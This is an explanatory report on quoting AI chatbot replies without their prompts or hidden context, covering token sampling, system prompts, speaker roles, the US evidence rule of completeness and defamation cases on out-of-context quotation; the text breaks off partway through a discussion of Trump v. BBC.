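# Quoting AI systems without the prompt: who is speaking, and what context should be shown

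## What shapes a model's answer and what an excerpt leaves out

People quote artificial intelligence (AI) systems in newspapers, court filings, research papers and social media posts. The words usually come from a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model generates text in response to other text, which can include a user's question, standing instructions from the company running the service, earlier messages and documents. Quotations often include only the reply, and readers may then attribute it to "the AI" much as they would attribute a remark to a person. Disputes over such quotations have arisen in defamation suits, copyright litigation and safety research. They concern who, if anyone, counts as the speaker, and how much of the surrounding material should be shown by whoever publishes the words.

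In this report, a model's output is the text it produces. The prompt is what a user sends, and the context is everything the model received before it produced the output, including the prompt. An excerpt is all or part of an output, shown without some of its context. The developer is the company that trained the model. The operator is the person or company that sets it up with instructions and puts it to use. OpenAI is both when it runs ChatGPT, but a shop that builds a customer-service chatbot on OpenAI's model is only an operator.

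### How a model produces text

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes text generation as a loop in which the model predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence, and predicts again from the longer sequence. For each prediction, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate step, called sampling, picks one.

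*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one turn of the loop with a vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the model assigns a score of 2.0 to "cat", 1.0 to "ball" and 0.1 to "car". A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Here zᵢ is the score of word i, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, "cat" gets a probability of 0.659, "ball" 0.242 and "car" 0.099. The program then draws a word at random using those probabilities, so about one run in three will continue with something other than "cat". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "cat" to about 0.86, and raising it to 2 lowers that probability to about 0.50. The chosen word joins the sequence and changes the probabilities for every word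 after it, so two runs that first differ at the fourth word can produce very different text.

For a whole reply, these probabilities multiply. If c is the context and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the output, then

P(output | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × P(y₃ | c, y₁, y₂) × …

*Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment, describes the same procedure. The prompt stays fixed, and the model draws each new token from a distribution conditional on the prompt and the tokens so far. An output is therefore one draw from a probability distribution that depends on the model, its settings and the context.

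Setting the temperature to zero makes the program always take the most probable token, but some variation remains. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces it to traffic on the server. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total, and occasionally a different token. Two people can therefore send identical text to the same model and get different replies.

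### What the context contains

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as "the set of tokens included when sampling" from a model. In an ordinary chatbot that set can include:

- The system prompt, meaning standing instructions from the developer or operator. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, separates OpenAI's own "system" messages from "developer" messages, its name for instructions from the firm that built the application. Users may not know that either exists, and the firm may not know about OpenAI's.
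- Custom instructions, which a user writes once and which then apply to every chat. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, they can run to 1,500 characters on the cheapest plans and 5,000 on the others. People who open a shared link to a chat do not see them.
- Saved memories and material from past chats. The example in OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* is a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch.
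- Earlier messages in the same conversation.
- Retrieved documents, such as web pages or files that the system looked up.
- Tool results, meaning the output of other programs that the model called, for instance a calculator or a search engine.

Even the user may have trouble listing all this. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has curated memories in the background from a user's chat history, in addition to saving what the user asks it to remember. According to OpenAI's help pages, remembered information can also be in archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it.

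Earlier messages can drop out of the context, too. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, OpenAI truncates it, and the user may not know which parts the model still receives. Agents, language models that take actions over many steps, often reach this limit. When Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reaches it, the model summarises the history. According to Anthropic, work then continues from the summary and the five most recently opened files. From then on, the output is no longer based on the full conversation shown on the user's screen.

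Some models also generate reasoning before the final answer. OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to the user or the operator, except perhaps as a summary. The reasoning is the model's own text, but the answer depends on it just as it depends on the prompt.

The model's version and sampling settings, such as temperature, also shape the answer, though neither is part of the text. Developers replace and update models under the same product name, so "according to ChatGPT" does not identify the version or the settings.

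### One sentence, four prompts

Suppose someone posts a screenshot of a single line from a chatbot: "Machines should replace humanity." Any of four ordinary prompts could have produced that line.

The user may have asked a plain question about what place machines should have in the future. Most readers will imagine this prompt, and in this case the quoted sentence does answer it. Readers would still be wrong to take it as a settled position that the model gives whenever anyone asks. The sentence is one sample, and the next hundred answers might all favour cooperation.

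Or the user may have wanted the opening line of a speech for a robot villain in a film. Anyone who saw only the sentence would infer that the chatbot was recommending the end of humanity, when it was writing fiction on request. In a milder example from OpenAI, a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the default rule against swearing.

The user may also have typed the sentence and told the model to repeat it word for word. A reader who sees only the excerpt would then wrongly suppose that the model composed it.

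Finally, the user may have told the model to complete "Machines should ___ humanity" with either "replace" or "enslave" and to return the full sentence without comment. The prompt ruled out coexistence and any objection to the question, but a reader who saw only "Machines should replace humanity" would infer a preference for replacing people over living alongside them.

A little probability makes the difference exact. Imagine two models, one prone to hostile statements about people and one not. How strongly the sentence counts as evidence that a chatbot is the hostile one depends on the ratio

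P(sentence | prompt, hostile model) / P(sentence | prompt, ordinary model).

When told to repeat the sentence, both models produce it nearly every time. The ratio is close to 1, so the reader learns that the model complies with such requests but almost nothing about whether it is hostile. The ratio is also near 1 for the villain's speech, because both models can write villains, and for the forced choice, because both available answers are hostile. For the plain question, the ratio would be 1,000 if the hostile model gave this answer once in ten runs and the ordinary one once in ten thousand. Alarm at the sentence is reasonable only if it answered the plain question, and the reader can't tell from the wording which of the four prompts was used.

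### Missing context and forgery

Context can go missing from a screenshot in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

Someone may have cut messages from the conversation. For example, a screenshot might show a villain's speech but crop out the user's request for it, which was directly above. A transcript, the record of the visible messages between user and model, would show what was cut, and the user normally has one.

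Other inputs are never visible in the conversation. Suppose the chatbot ran on a website for a science-fiction game, and the operator's system prompt told the model to play a machine at war with humans. A user who asked the plain question could publish every message on the screen in good faith and still mislead readers, because the transcript would not include the system prompt. That prompt would be in the operator's settings and perhaps in the log, the record of the exchange kept by the company or person running the model.

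Unshown attempts are harder to detect. A user might ask the same plain question two hundred times and post only the one reply that sounded sinister. Each try raises the chance of getting at least one rare output. Even with the full transcript of that exchange and the system prompt, a reader couldn't tell how typical the reply was without having the other transcripts, or at least an honest count of them.

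Forgery is a separate problem from missing context. A forger types the sentence into an image editor, or alters the text of a web page before taking the screenshot. A screenshot is authentic if a model produced the output as shown. All four versions of the example can be authentic, and so can the one reply in two hundred. People tend to expect too much from proof that a screenshot is real, because an authentic record may be badly incomplete.

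OpenAI lets firms that build on its models submit conversations containing "assistant" messages that the model never generated. A firm could write a few hostile lines, label them as the model's earlier replies and ask it to continue. The model would have written only the final reply, but the firm's lines would look exactly like it in a transcript.

An excerpt is complete if it includes the context a fair reader needs to understand the output, which may be very little. For the repeated sentence, the user's instruction to repeat it is enough. A saved memory about Thai food doesn't help anyone understand the villain's speech, and a person may have good reason to keep it private. Deciding what a fair reader needs takes judgement, though, and the person who picked the excerpt is often not the best one to decide.

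### Animator, author and principal

Human speech has these complications too. The sociologist Erving Goffman argued in *Forms of Talk* (1981) that the word "speaker" conflates three roles. The animator, or "talking machine", utters the words. The author chooses the words and the sentiments they express. The principal is "someone whose position is established by the words that are spoken", the party they commit. In everyday conversation one person usually fills all three roles. Different people fill them when a clerk reads out a deposition, or when an interpreter translates a politician's speech that somebody else wrote.

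*Interactive Footing* (Goodwin, 2007) applies the scheme to a recorded dinner-table story. Ann tells friends that her husband Don, while visiting some people's new house, asked whether they had picked the wallpaper or been forced to accept it. Ann is the animator of the question, while Don is its author and principal and bears the embarrassment of having asked it.

Applied to the four prompts, the roles fall out roughly as follows.

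| Prompt | Animator | Author | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | The model | The model | In dispute |
| Villain's speech | The model | The model, to the user's order | The villain, a fictional character |
| Request to repeat | The model | The user | The user, if anyone |
| Forced choice | The model | Mostly the user, who wrote the frame and both options | No one, on this evidence |

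Goffman had people in mind, and calling a model an author here means only that the sampling process picked the words. Even so, the table shows why the sentence misleads when it is quoted alone. Goffman observed that listeners commonly hear an unadorned utterance such as "Shut the window" as the speaker's own present wish. But if somebody has just asked what a third person said, everyone takes the same words as a quotation. Without that question, they would be heard as a command again.

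Goodwin also criticized the scheme for analyzing the speaker in detail but treating the hearer as a simple recipient, even though Don, sitting beside Ann, was visibly shaping how the story went. The objection is stronger for a chatbot, because its "hearer" wrote the prompt and sometimes dictated the answer.

The roles can shift again when someone sends or reposts the text. In the Danish study *Når ChatGPT tager ordet*, Larsen (2024) had three people draft emails with ChatGPT, and treated the program as author and the sender as both principal and animator. The participants first described ChatGPT as a mere tool, but when they imagined sending the message, they said that they could stand behind it but that the words were not really theirs. Three interviews can't establish how people in general feel about this, but they do show the roles separating in practice. Someone who posts a screenshot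 of the villain's line is in a different position, because they animate it for a new audience without necessarily endorsing it. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise treats a person's dialogue with a model and the publication of the model's text elsewhere as separate problems.

The speaker of an output could be the user, who wrote the prompt; the operator, who supplied the standing instructions and made the system available to the public; or the developer, whose training gave the model its tendencies. Some people would name the model itself, or the character it plays in a given conversation. There may also be no speaker. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes a position of this kind, arguing that a model lacks the intentions that words need to mean anything and that readers supply the meaning themselves.

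## The rule of completeness in American evidence law

American courts use the rule of completeness to deal with misleading excerpts. *Two Rules of Completeness* (Bouck, 2025) gives the example of a prosecutor who reads the jury a defendant's words "The murder weapon was mine" and leaves out the rest, "but I had sold it months earlier." The rule lets the defence put the missing words before the jury. In federal trials it is Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and states have their own versions. Judges who apply it have to decide how much of a conversation listeners need in order to understand one part of it, and the same question arises when someone quotes a language model.

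### What Rule 106 provides

The current text took effect on 1 December 2023. It has two sentences, which the table gives in order.

| Words of the rule | What they mean |
|---|---|
| "If a party introduces all or part of a statement," | The rule applies once one side has put someone's words into evidence. Those words can be a whole statement, if another statement is needed to understand it. |
| "an adverse party" | Only the opponent can invoke the rule, and the opponent is free not to. |
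| "may require the introduction, at that time," | The opponent can interrupt and need not wait for its own turn to present evidence. Judges may also allow the addition later. |
| "of any other part—or any other statement—" | The addition can come from the same document or conversation, or from a different one. |
| "that in fairness ought to be considered at the same time." | This is the test that the judge applies. |
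| "The adverse party may do so over a hearsay objection." | The side that offered the excerpt cannot use the hearsay rule to keep the rest out. |

The fairness test is narrower than the word "fairness" suggests. A judge can allow completion only where a party "has created a misimpression about the statement" and the proposed addition corrects it. This standard comes from a note by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts these rules, reprinted in *Evidence* (Capra, Saltzburg and Arguello, 2023).

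The gun owner's words about the sale pass this test because, without them, jurors would think he had admitted owning the weapon on the day of the murder. The committee contrasts him with a suspect who first denies guilt and later admits it. Jurors who hear only the admission still understand correctly what the suspect admitted, so the earlier denial is not admissible merely because it contradicts the admission. Many things that a party would like the jury to hear fail this test.

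### The two changes of 2023

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it because the opponent could not cross-examine the speaker when it was made. A prosecutor may use a defendant's admissions against him, but the defendant's own favourable remarks are usually hearsay when the defence offers them. Before 2023, a prosecutor could therefore introduce a defendant's statement that he had owned the gun, then object when the defence offered his statement that he had sold it.

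Federal courts disagreed about whether that objection should succeed. On one view, a completeness rule controlled only the order of evidence and could not make inadmissible words admissible. An Alaska appeals court had suggested the same about its state's rule but abandoned that reading in 2023. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had rejected this view in 1986, warning of "distorted and misleading trials". The committee agreed with the Washington court, reasoning that a party that presents a distortion forfeits the right to object to the words that would correct it.

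The second change extended the rule to unrecorded speech. The old rule covered only writings and recordings, so a lawyer who wanted to complete an account of a conversation had to rely on the common law or on Rule 611(a), which gives judges control over how the parties present evidence. Most courts admitted the missing words on one of these grounds. But the committee considered this "a trap for the unwary", because these disputes tend to arise suddenly during trial. The party asking for completion must offer evidence that someone spoke the missing words, and a judge can exclude them if the trouble of proving them substantially outweighs their value. Team Evidence's *2023 Amendment*, a short note from the writers of an evidence casebook, suggests that the amendment may not have been strictly necessary but welcomes it for ending the confusion.

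### The common law behind the rule

John Henry Wigmore, who wrote a leading American treatise on evidence, stated the common-law rule that when one side introduces part of an utterance, the opponent may introduce the rest, so that the court has "a complete understanding of the total tenor and effect of the utterance".

English judges had left two versions of the rule of completeness. In The Queen's Case (1820), they let a party bring in everything it had said in the same conversation that related to the subject of the lawsuit. In Prince v. Samo (1838), they allowed only what would "qualify or explain" the part already in evidence. Bouck calls these the broad and narrow standards and traces both through American case law. In 1890, a Missouri appeals court surveyed the American decisions and found it "next to impossible" to extract a single rule from them.

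Wigmore preferred the narrow standard but conceded that its limits were unclear. He wrote that "the whole of thought" had to be complete, not a paragraph or a page, and he doubted that the law could find a fixed test for that. United States v. Williston (2017) illustrates the difficulty. The prosecution in a murder case played parts of a videotaped interrogation to show that the suspect looked unnatural and remorseless. The defence wanted the jury to see other parts, in which the suspect cried. The trial judge refused, and an appeals court upheld the refusal on the ground that those clips were not needed to explain the ones already shown. This seems wrong even by the narrow standard, since crying bears directly on whether someone looks remorseless. However, the trial judge had offered to play the entire video, and the defence had declined because it contained other damaging statements.

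The committee that wrote the original Rule 106, which became law in 1975, avoided picking either standard by using the word "fairness". The Justice Department objected that the word was vague and wanted to limit completion to material from the same document on the same subject, but the committee refused.

The Supreme Court treated the subject most fully in Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey (1988). The parties disputed whether a defect or pilot error had caused a Navy aircraft to crash. Rainey, a flight instructor whose wife had died piloting the plane, had written a letter arguing that the engine lost power. At trial the defence questioned him about two remarks in the letter that helped its case. He had written that his wife had worried that her trainee was too tired to fly, and that one of the two pilots had made an unexpected sharp turn. When Rainey's own lawyer asked about the letter's main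 conclusion, the judge did not let Rainey answer, ruling that the answer would be an inadmissible opinion.

The Supreme Court sided with Rainey without relying on Rule 106. It held that if only another portion of a document can prevent a distortion, that portion is "ipso facto relevant" and admissible under the ordinary relevance rules. The Court also remarked in passing that Rule 106 had partially codified the common law, which left open how much of the common law still applied.

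Scholars still disagree about that. In a 1995 article that Bouck cites, Dale Nance found that the broad standard had gained little ground in the United States except for statements by criminal defendants. Daniel Capra and Liesa Richter, who argued for an amendment in 2020, wrote that in principle no common law of evidence remains under the federal rules, though judges still use it for guidance. Capra is the reporter, or chief drafter, for the committee, which wrote in 2023 that it meant to displace the common-law rule altogether.

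Bouck argues that the broad standard still survives in the word "fairness". Beech Aircraft held that relevance alone lets in whatever corrects a distortion, so Bouck reasons that Rule 106 must exist to let in something more. But Rule 106 also overrides hearsay objections and lets the opponent interrupt, so it would have a purpose without the broad standard. The committee tentatively decided to cut a sentence from its note about covering completeness questions "under one rule", and Bouck infers from this that the common law persists. That sentence is still in the note as Capra and colleagues print it. A better argument for Bouck's view is that courts must follow the words of a rule, not the committee's commentary, and "fairness" can bear either meaning. For now, a federal judge is more likely to adopt the narrow reading.

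Some courts do apply the broad standard. Military courts and Georgia each have a second completeness rule for admissions, and Georgia's gives the other side a right to "all the conversation connected therewith". But Georgia's supreme court treated two phone calls from a prison as separate conversations because they covered different topics and unrelated calls came between them. A judge could well separate two chats with the same chatbot for the same reasons.

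### Six messages, one exhibit

Suppose a man named Cole is on trial for burgling a country house. His laptop contains a six-message exchange with a chatbot, and the prosecution introduces only the fifth message, in which the chatbot wrote, "Go in through the kitchen window after the guard's second round."

The chatbot had opened with a greeting. In the second message, Cole said he was writing a detective story set in a country house and needed a name for the butler. The chatbot suggested some names in the third. Cole then asked, "How should the thief get in?" The prosecution's exhibit was the chatbot's reply. In the sixth message, Cole added that he would never steal anything himself.

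A judge would start with the impression the exhibit gives by itself, that Cole asked for help with a burglary and got it. The fourth message partly corrects this by mentioning "the thief" in the third person, but a reader could still think the question was about a real burglary. The second message makes clear that the thief is a character, so fairness requires both messages. The greeting and the butler's name don't change the meaning of the fifth message and can be left out.

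The sixth message is a harder case, because jurors might well want to hear it. But it resembles the suspect's denial in the committee's example, because it supports Cole's side of the story without changing what the chatbot's sentence meant. A judge who follows the narrow standard would therefore leave it out, and the jury would see the second, fourth and fifth messages. A judge who used the broad standard would probably admit the whole exchange.

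If the prosecutor objects to the second message as hearsay, the objection now fails. The defence can use the message to show that the chatbot was asked for fiction and supplied it, whether or not Cole was telling the truth. If the defence also wants the jury to conclude that Cole really was writing a story, it is using the message as proof of a fact. The amended rule permits this when the added statement must be true to correct the false impression, as with the sale of the gun. The jurors can still disbelieve Cole, and the prosecution can argue that he invented the story as a pretext for getting information out of the chatbot, as people sometimes do.

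Now suppose the chatbot ran on a website for novelists, and the operator's system prompt told the model to treat every question as part of a work of fiction. Cole never saw this instruction, but it could still qualify under Rule 106, which extends to "any other statement". The Justice Department proposed limiting the rule to statements in the same document, which would have excluded the instruction, but that limit never became law.

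Whether fairness requires the system prompt depends on what the prosecution is using the fifth message to prove. If the point is to prove Cole's intentions, an instruction he did not know about is weak evidence, and the second and fourth messages have already corrected the false impression. The judge would probably exclude the system prompt. The answer could change if Cole had typed only "How should the thief get in?", because the system prompt might then be the only sign that the reply was fiction. It would also change if the owner of the house sued the operator for supplying a burglary plan, because the dispute would then be about how the operator had set up the chatbot, and jurors who saw the output without the system prompt would be badly misled.

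Rule 106 governs what the jury hears and when, so it would not help Cole obtain the system prompt. Separate disclosure rules govern access to unseen material before trial, as in the disputes over test prompts in Tremblay v. OpenAI and Concord v. Anthropic. Cole would also need proof that the instruction was in place on the day of the chat.

### Whether an output is a "statement"

So far the example has assumed that the chatbot's sentence is a statement. For hearsay purposes, Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion. A language model is not a person, so on a literal reading its output cannot be hearsay. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, gives a different reason in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). He writes that the hearsay rule is "likely to be inapplicable" to AI output because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody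 can cross-examine an AI process. This is the committee's working view and does not bind any court.

If an output is not a statement under a literal reading of Rule 801, an opponent might argue that it is not one under Rule 106 either, and that nobody can demand the rest of the chat.

There are good reasons to reject that argument. The definition in Rule 801 applies to the hearsay rules, and Rule 106 is not one of them. Until 2023, Rule 106 also covered "a writing or recorded statement", and a chat transcript is a writing. The committee removed those words to extend the rule to speech and sign language, so it would make little sense to read the change as excluding transcripts.

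A party could also rely on Beech Aircraft to complete a transcript, whoever or whatever produced the text, because the Supreme Court's reasoning there applied to portions of a "document". That party would lose the right to interrupt, although a judge could permit an interruption under Rule 611(a).

Prompts raise fewer problems than outputs. A person usually writes them, and many are questions or instructions that assert nothing. Cole's question about the thief would be admitted to show what the chatbot was answering, which is not a hearsay use.

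A court might instead treat the output as the words of the company that runs the chatbot. A customer suing the company could then introduce the output as the company's own statement, much as a prosecutor introduces a defendant's admission. So the hearsay problem depends partly on who counts as the speaker, and courts have not settled that.

### Proposed Rule 707

If the hearsay rule does not apply to a model's output, something else has to protect juries from unreliable output. Under Rule 702, an expert witness must rely on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and must apply those methods reliably to the case. A party could avoid these requirements by offering a technician's printout of an AI system's conclusion without calling an expert. The committee proposed Rule 707 to prevent this. As first published, the rule would have applied the Rule 702 standards to "machine-generated" evidence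 offered without an expert, if the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a human. One of Furman's examples is a program that determines how similar two works of art are.

Rule 707 is still a proposal. The public could comment on it from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Civil Liberties Union was among those who wanted a rule soon, because parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others wanted to wait and see how AI developed. Some critics feared that the rule would itself encourage parties to do without experts. In Law360's *Key Details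 To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the law professor Andrea Roth replies that "the status quo already allows this".

On 7 May 2026 the committee revised the draft but chose not to advance it, and in June its parent committee sent it back for more study. The revised text refers to "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee met again in Boston on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes (Brinsa, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, 2026). Officials are "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI rules project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

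The commentary on the revised draft bears on missing context because it directs judges to consider the inputs to the system, the records it keeps or deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A lawyer who offered a chatbot's opinion without the prompt would struggle on all of these points. Even if Rule 707 took effect, it would not cover most quoted chats. The prosecution in Cole's trial is offering the fifth message to show what Cole asked for and received, not as an expert opinion on how to enter a house.

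### Excerpts outside the courtroom

Rule 106 works because the opponent, the judge and the jurors are all present when the excerpt is introduced. The opponent has a strong reason to object and often knows what is missing. The judge decides what to add, and the same jurors hear both the excerpt and the addition, if necessary one straight after the other.

Someone who posts a screenshot of a chatbot's reply faces no adverse party. The chatbot cannot object, and its developer may never see the post and may have privacy reasons not to publish the user's chat. Readers who doubt the excerpt usually do not have the other messages, and the person who has them is often the one who cropped them out. If the full exchange surfaces a week later, it may reach only some of the people who saw the original post. Courts worry about such delay even within a single trial. In Beech Aircraft, the Supreme Court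 recognised that an out-of-context statement can cause prejudice that later evidence cannot repair.

Rule 106 also imposes no duty on publishers. If a newspaper printed the fifth message alone under Cole's name, Cole could not use the rule to make it print the second and fourth. He would have to rely on another area of law, such as defamation.

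## Quotation out of context in defamation law

If a newspaper printed the chatbot's burglary advice under Cole's name and left out his request for fiction, Cole could try suing for defamation, the legal claim for damage to reputation. The rules differ between countries and between American states. In California, a person who sues has to show roughly the following:

- The defendant published a statement of fact about that person, which only requires that someone else received it.
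- The statement was false.
- No privilege protected it. Newspapers, for instance, can usually report fairly and accurately on what happens in court.
- It tended to injure the person's reputation, or it caused a specific loss.
- The defendant was at fault.

A private individual who sues for defamation usually has to show only that the publisher was careless. Public officials and public figures who sue in the United States must prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. The term means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, not that it acted out of spite. A publisher is reckless only if it actually had serious doubts about the statement's truth. A reporter who honestly misunderstood a public figure's words will therefore usually win, even if the mistake was careless.

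A quotation can be false because the quoted words assert something untrue or because the person never said them. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), Justice Anthony Kennedy used the example of John Lennon's reported remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a reporter had invented it, Lennon might have had a claim whether or not the band was more popular, because the remark would have attributed to him an attitude he did not hold. Kennedy also noted that readers find it especially easy to believe damaging things that people say about themselves. A chatbot's line about replacing humanity is probably also easier to believe because it reads like a confession.

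Kennedy wrote that "an exact quotation out of context can distort meaning", even when the speaker said every word of it.

### Masson and the test of material change

The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives after criticising Freud's theories in a 1981 lecture. Janet Malcolm interviewed him for *The New Yorker*, which published her article in 1983. Its lengthy quotations made Masson seem vain and arrogant. He sued, and the dispute over six passages reached the U.S. Supreme Court. None matched anything in more than 40 hours of taped interviews. Malcolm said she had also taken notes of unrecorded conversations, but Masson denied making the statements.

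The lower courts had dismissed the case before trial, so the justices had to assume that Masson was telling the truth and ask whether a jury could find in his favour.

| What the article had Masson saying | What he said on tape | Could a jury find a material difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Two senior colleagues regarded him as "an intellectual gigolo" | They felt he was "a private asset but a public liability" | Yes |
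| He would have made Freud's house a place of "sex, women, fun" | Freud's library was "priceless"; separately, he and another analyst would have "great parties" there | Yes, though this was a closer question |
| He took the middle name Moussaieff because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it", and it was a return to his roots | No |
| He didn't know why he had added a remark about the sterility of psychoanalysis to a paper | He added it because he believed it | Yes |
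| Analysts would call him the greatest analyst after Freud | He held a position that no other analyst held | Yes |
| He was the wrong man to do "the honorable thing" and keep quiet | He was the wrong man for a plea that also offered to save his face and perhaps restore his job | Yes |

The test was whether the alteration produced "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". Masson had wanted a stricter rule, under which any deliberate change beyond correcting grammar or syntax would count as a knowing falsehood. Kennedy rejected it for practical reasons. Reporters who work from notes have to reconstruct sentences, and even those with a recording must add punctuation and make rambling speech readable. Kennedy saw no way for judges to separate this tidying from other edits except by asking what the words meant to a reasonable reader. An edit that doesn't change the meaning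 also doesn't injure anyone's reputation.

The justices also rejected the appeals court's rule, which would have favoured publishers by protecting altered quotations that were a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said. Kennedy reasoned that readers take quotation marks to mean they are getting the speaker's words, not the writer's interpretation of them.

Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, objected that under the majority's test "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much". White thought that writers who were unsure of the exact words could paraphrase. His objection is stronger for chatbot quotations than it was for the interview quotations in Masson. A chatbot's output is already written down, so anyone can copy it exactly, and most of Kennedy's reasons for tolerating altered wording do not apply. But people who quote a long chat still have to leave things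 out, and the only sensible way to judge an omission is by its effect on the meaning.

The "wrong man" passage is the closest of the six to a cropped chat. Masson was recounting an argument with Kurt Eissler, the head of the archives, who had urged him to stay silent about his dismissal. Malcolm kept Masson's remark that Eissler "had the wrong man" but cut some of the inducements that Eissler had offered just before it. The cut made Masson seem to be refusing to behave honourably, when he had been refusing to be bought off. The omitted inducements were part of what Masson was responding to, much as a prompt is what a model responds to. The trial judge had treated the cut as an editorial decision that courts could not review, but the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed.

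Masson had won only the right to a trial. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a second jury found some of the statements false and one of them defamatory, but decided that Malcolm had not been reckless.

### Price and the hypothetical rich man

Frederick Price was a television preacher known for teaching that God rewards believers with prosperity. In March 2007 the ABC programme *20/20* ran a report on wealthy ministers. A member of Price's congregation said her donations were well spent. The correspondent, John Stossel, then told viewers that her pastor "boasts", and the programme cut to Price in the pulpit: "I live in a 25-room mansion. I have my own $6 million yacht." Price also listed a private jet, a helicopter and seven luxury cars. Stossel commented, "At least he tells people about it".

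In the full sermon, Price was speaking as an imaginary man who had all these things but was spiritually unfulfilled. ABC broadcast a retraction in May, in which Stossel apologised for using the quote out of context, but Price sued anyway.

ABC asked for early dismissal under a California law that lets courts throw out weak lawsuits over speech on public issues. It contested only whether the clip was false, so that Price could not demand evidence about what ABC's staff had known or intended. The trial judge compared the possessions described in the clip with Price's own. Price had an 8,000-square-foot house worth $4.6 million, a Rolls-Royce and the use of his church's private jet, and had talked publicly about his prosperity. The judge concluded that the clip was "substantially true" and dismissed the case.

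The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that part of the decision. In *Price v. Stossel*, Schroeder (2010) held that because ABC had presented the words as a quotation, the judge should have followed *Masson* and compared what the clip conveyed as broadcast with what Price's words meant in the sermon. In the clip Price appeared to be describing his own life, but in the sermon he was telling a story about somebody else. That was a material change, although every word in the clip was his. Schroeder added that quotations carry particular weight on television, where viewers see and hear the person speaking.

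According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, ABC and the other defendants protested that *Masson* did not require judges to ignore everything else Price had said about his wealth. They had a point about harm, because viewers who already knew that Price boasted of his riches might not think much less of him after seeing the clip. But Schroeder expressly left the extent of the damage undecided, along with ABC's intent, and Price's other statements don't change the fact that the clip presented a parable as a boast.

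The case closely resembles the example of the robot villain's speech. If the user published the villain's line under the headline "Chatbot wants to replace us", a judge following Schroeder's method would compare the line's meaning under that headline with its meaning in the chat. The user could not defend the headline by showing that the chatbot had given hostile answers on other occasions, just as ABC could not rely on Price's real house. The user would have to quote those answers instead, with their prompts.

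The comparison is less reliable when the role-play comes from a hidden system prompt. Anyone with a recording of Price's sermon could hear that he was telling a story, but a journalist with only a screenshot could not see the operator's instruction. Stossel said on air that ABC had believed Price was talking about himself. If a jury accepted a similar explanation from the journalist, a public figure's claim would fail for lack of actual malice, however misleading the quotation was. The user who asked for a villain and then cropped out the request could not offer that explanation.

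### Reading the whole publication

In *Price* the court looked outside the broadcast to find what had been omitted. English courts have also heard claims about only part of what a newspaper published. Tan (1995), in *Libel cannot be based on just the headlines*, reported the House of Lords' decision in a claim by Anne Charleston and Ian Smith, who played Madge and Harold Bishop in the soap opera *Neighbours*. The *News of the World* had printed pictures from a pornographic computer game whose makers had put the actors' faces on other people's bodies. The headline was "Strewth! What's Harold up to with our Madge?", but the article explained that the actors were unwitting stars of the game.

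The actors conceded that the article as a whole did not defame them, but argued that many readers would have seen only the headline and the pictures. The Lords rejected this argument. In English libel law, a publication has a single meaning, the one a reasonable reader would take from all of it, and "the bane and antidote must be taken together". Lord Bridge thought that people who read no further than the headline and pictures could hardly be called ordinary, reasonable and fair-minded.

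Publishers cannot put the correction wherever they like, though. Lord Nicholls warned in *Charleston and Another v News Group Newspapers Ltd and Another* that those who print defamatory headlines "are playing with fire". An ordinary reader might miss a correction far down the article, especially on a continuation page.

An English newspaper that quoted the villain's line in a headline would therefore be fairly safe if its first paragraph explained the request for a film script. The risk would be greater if readers had to follow a link to find the prompt. Someone who reposted only the headline would be publishing it anew without the explanation, and probably could not rely on the original article. The rule also leaves much confusion without a remedy, because many people read only headlines.

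### Trump v. BBC

A current American case concerns a quotation assembled from two parts of a speech. In October 2024, a week before the presidential election, the BBC broadcast a documentary with a twelve-second extract from Donald Trump's speech of 6 January 2021. In the extract, Trump appears to tell supporters that they will walk to the Capitol together and "fight like hell". Turley (2026), in *Trump Wins Major Ruling in Defamation Lawsuit Against BBC*, sets out the original passages, which came 55 minutes apart. The extract left out Trump's statement that they would "cheer on" members of Congress, which followed his remark about walking to the Capitol, and his call for supporters to make their voices heard "peacefully and patriotically".

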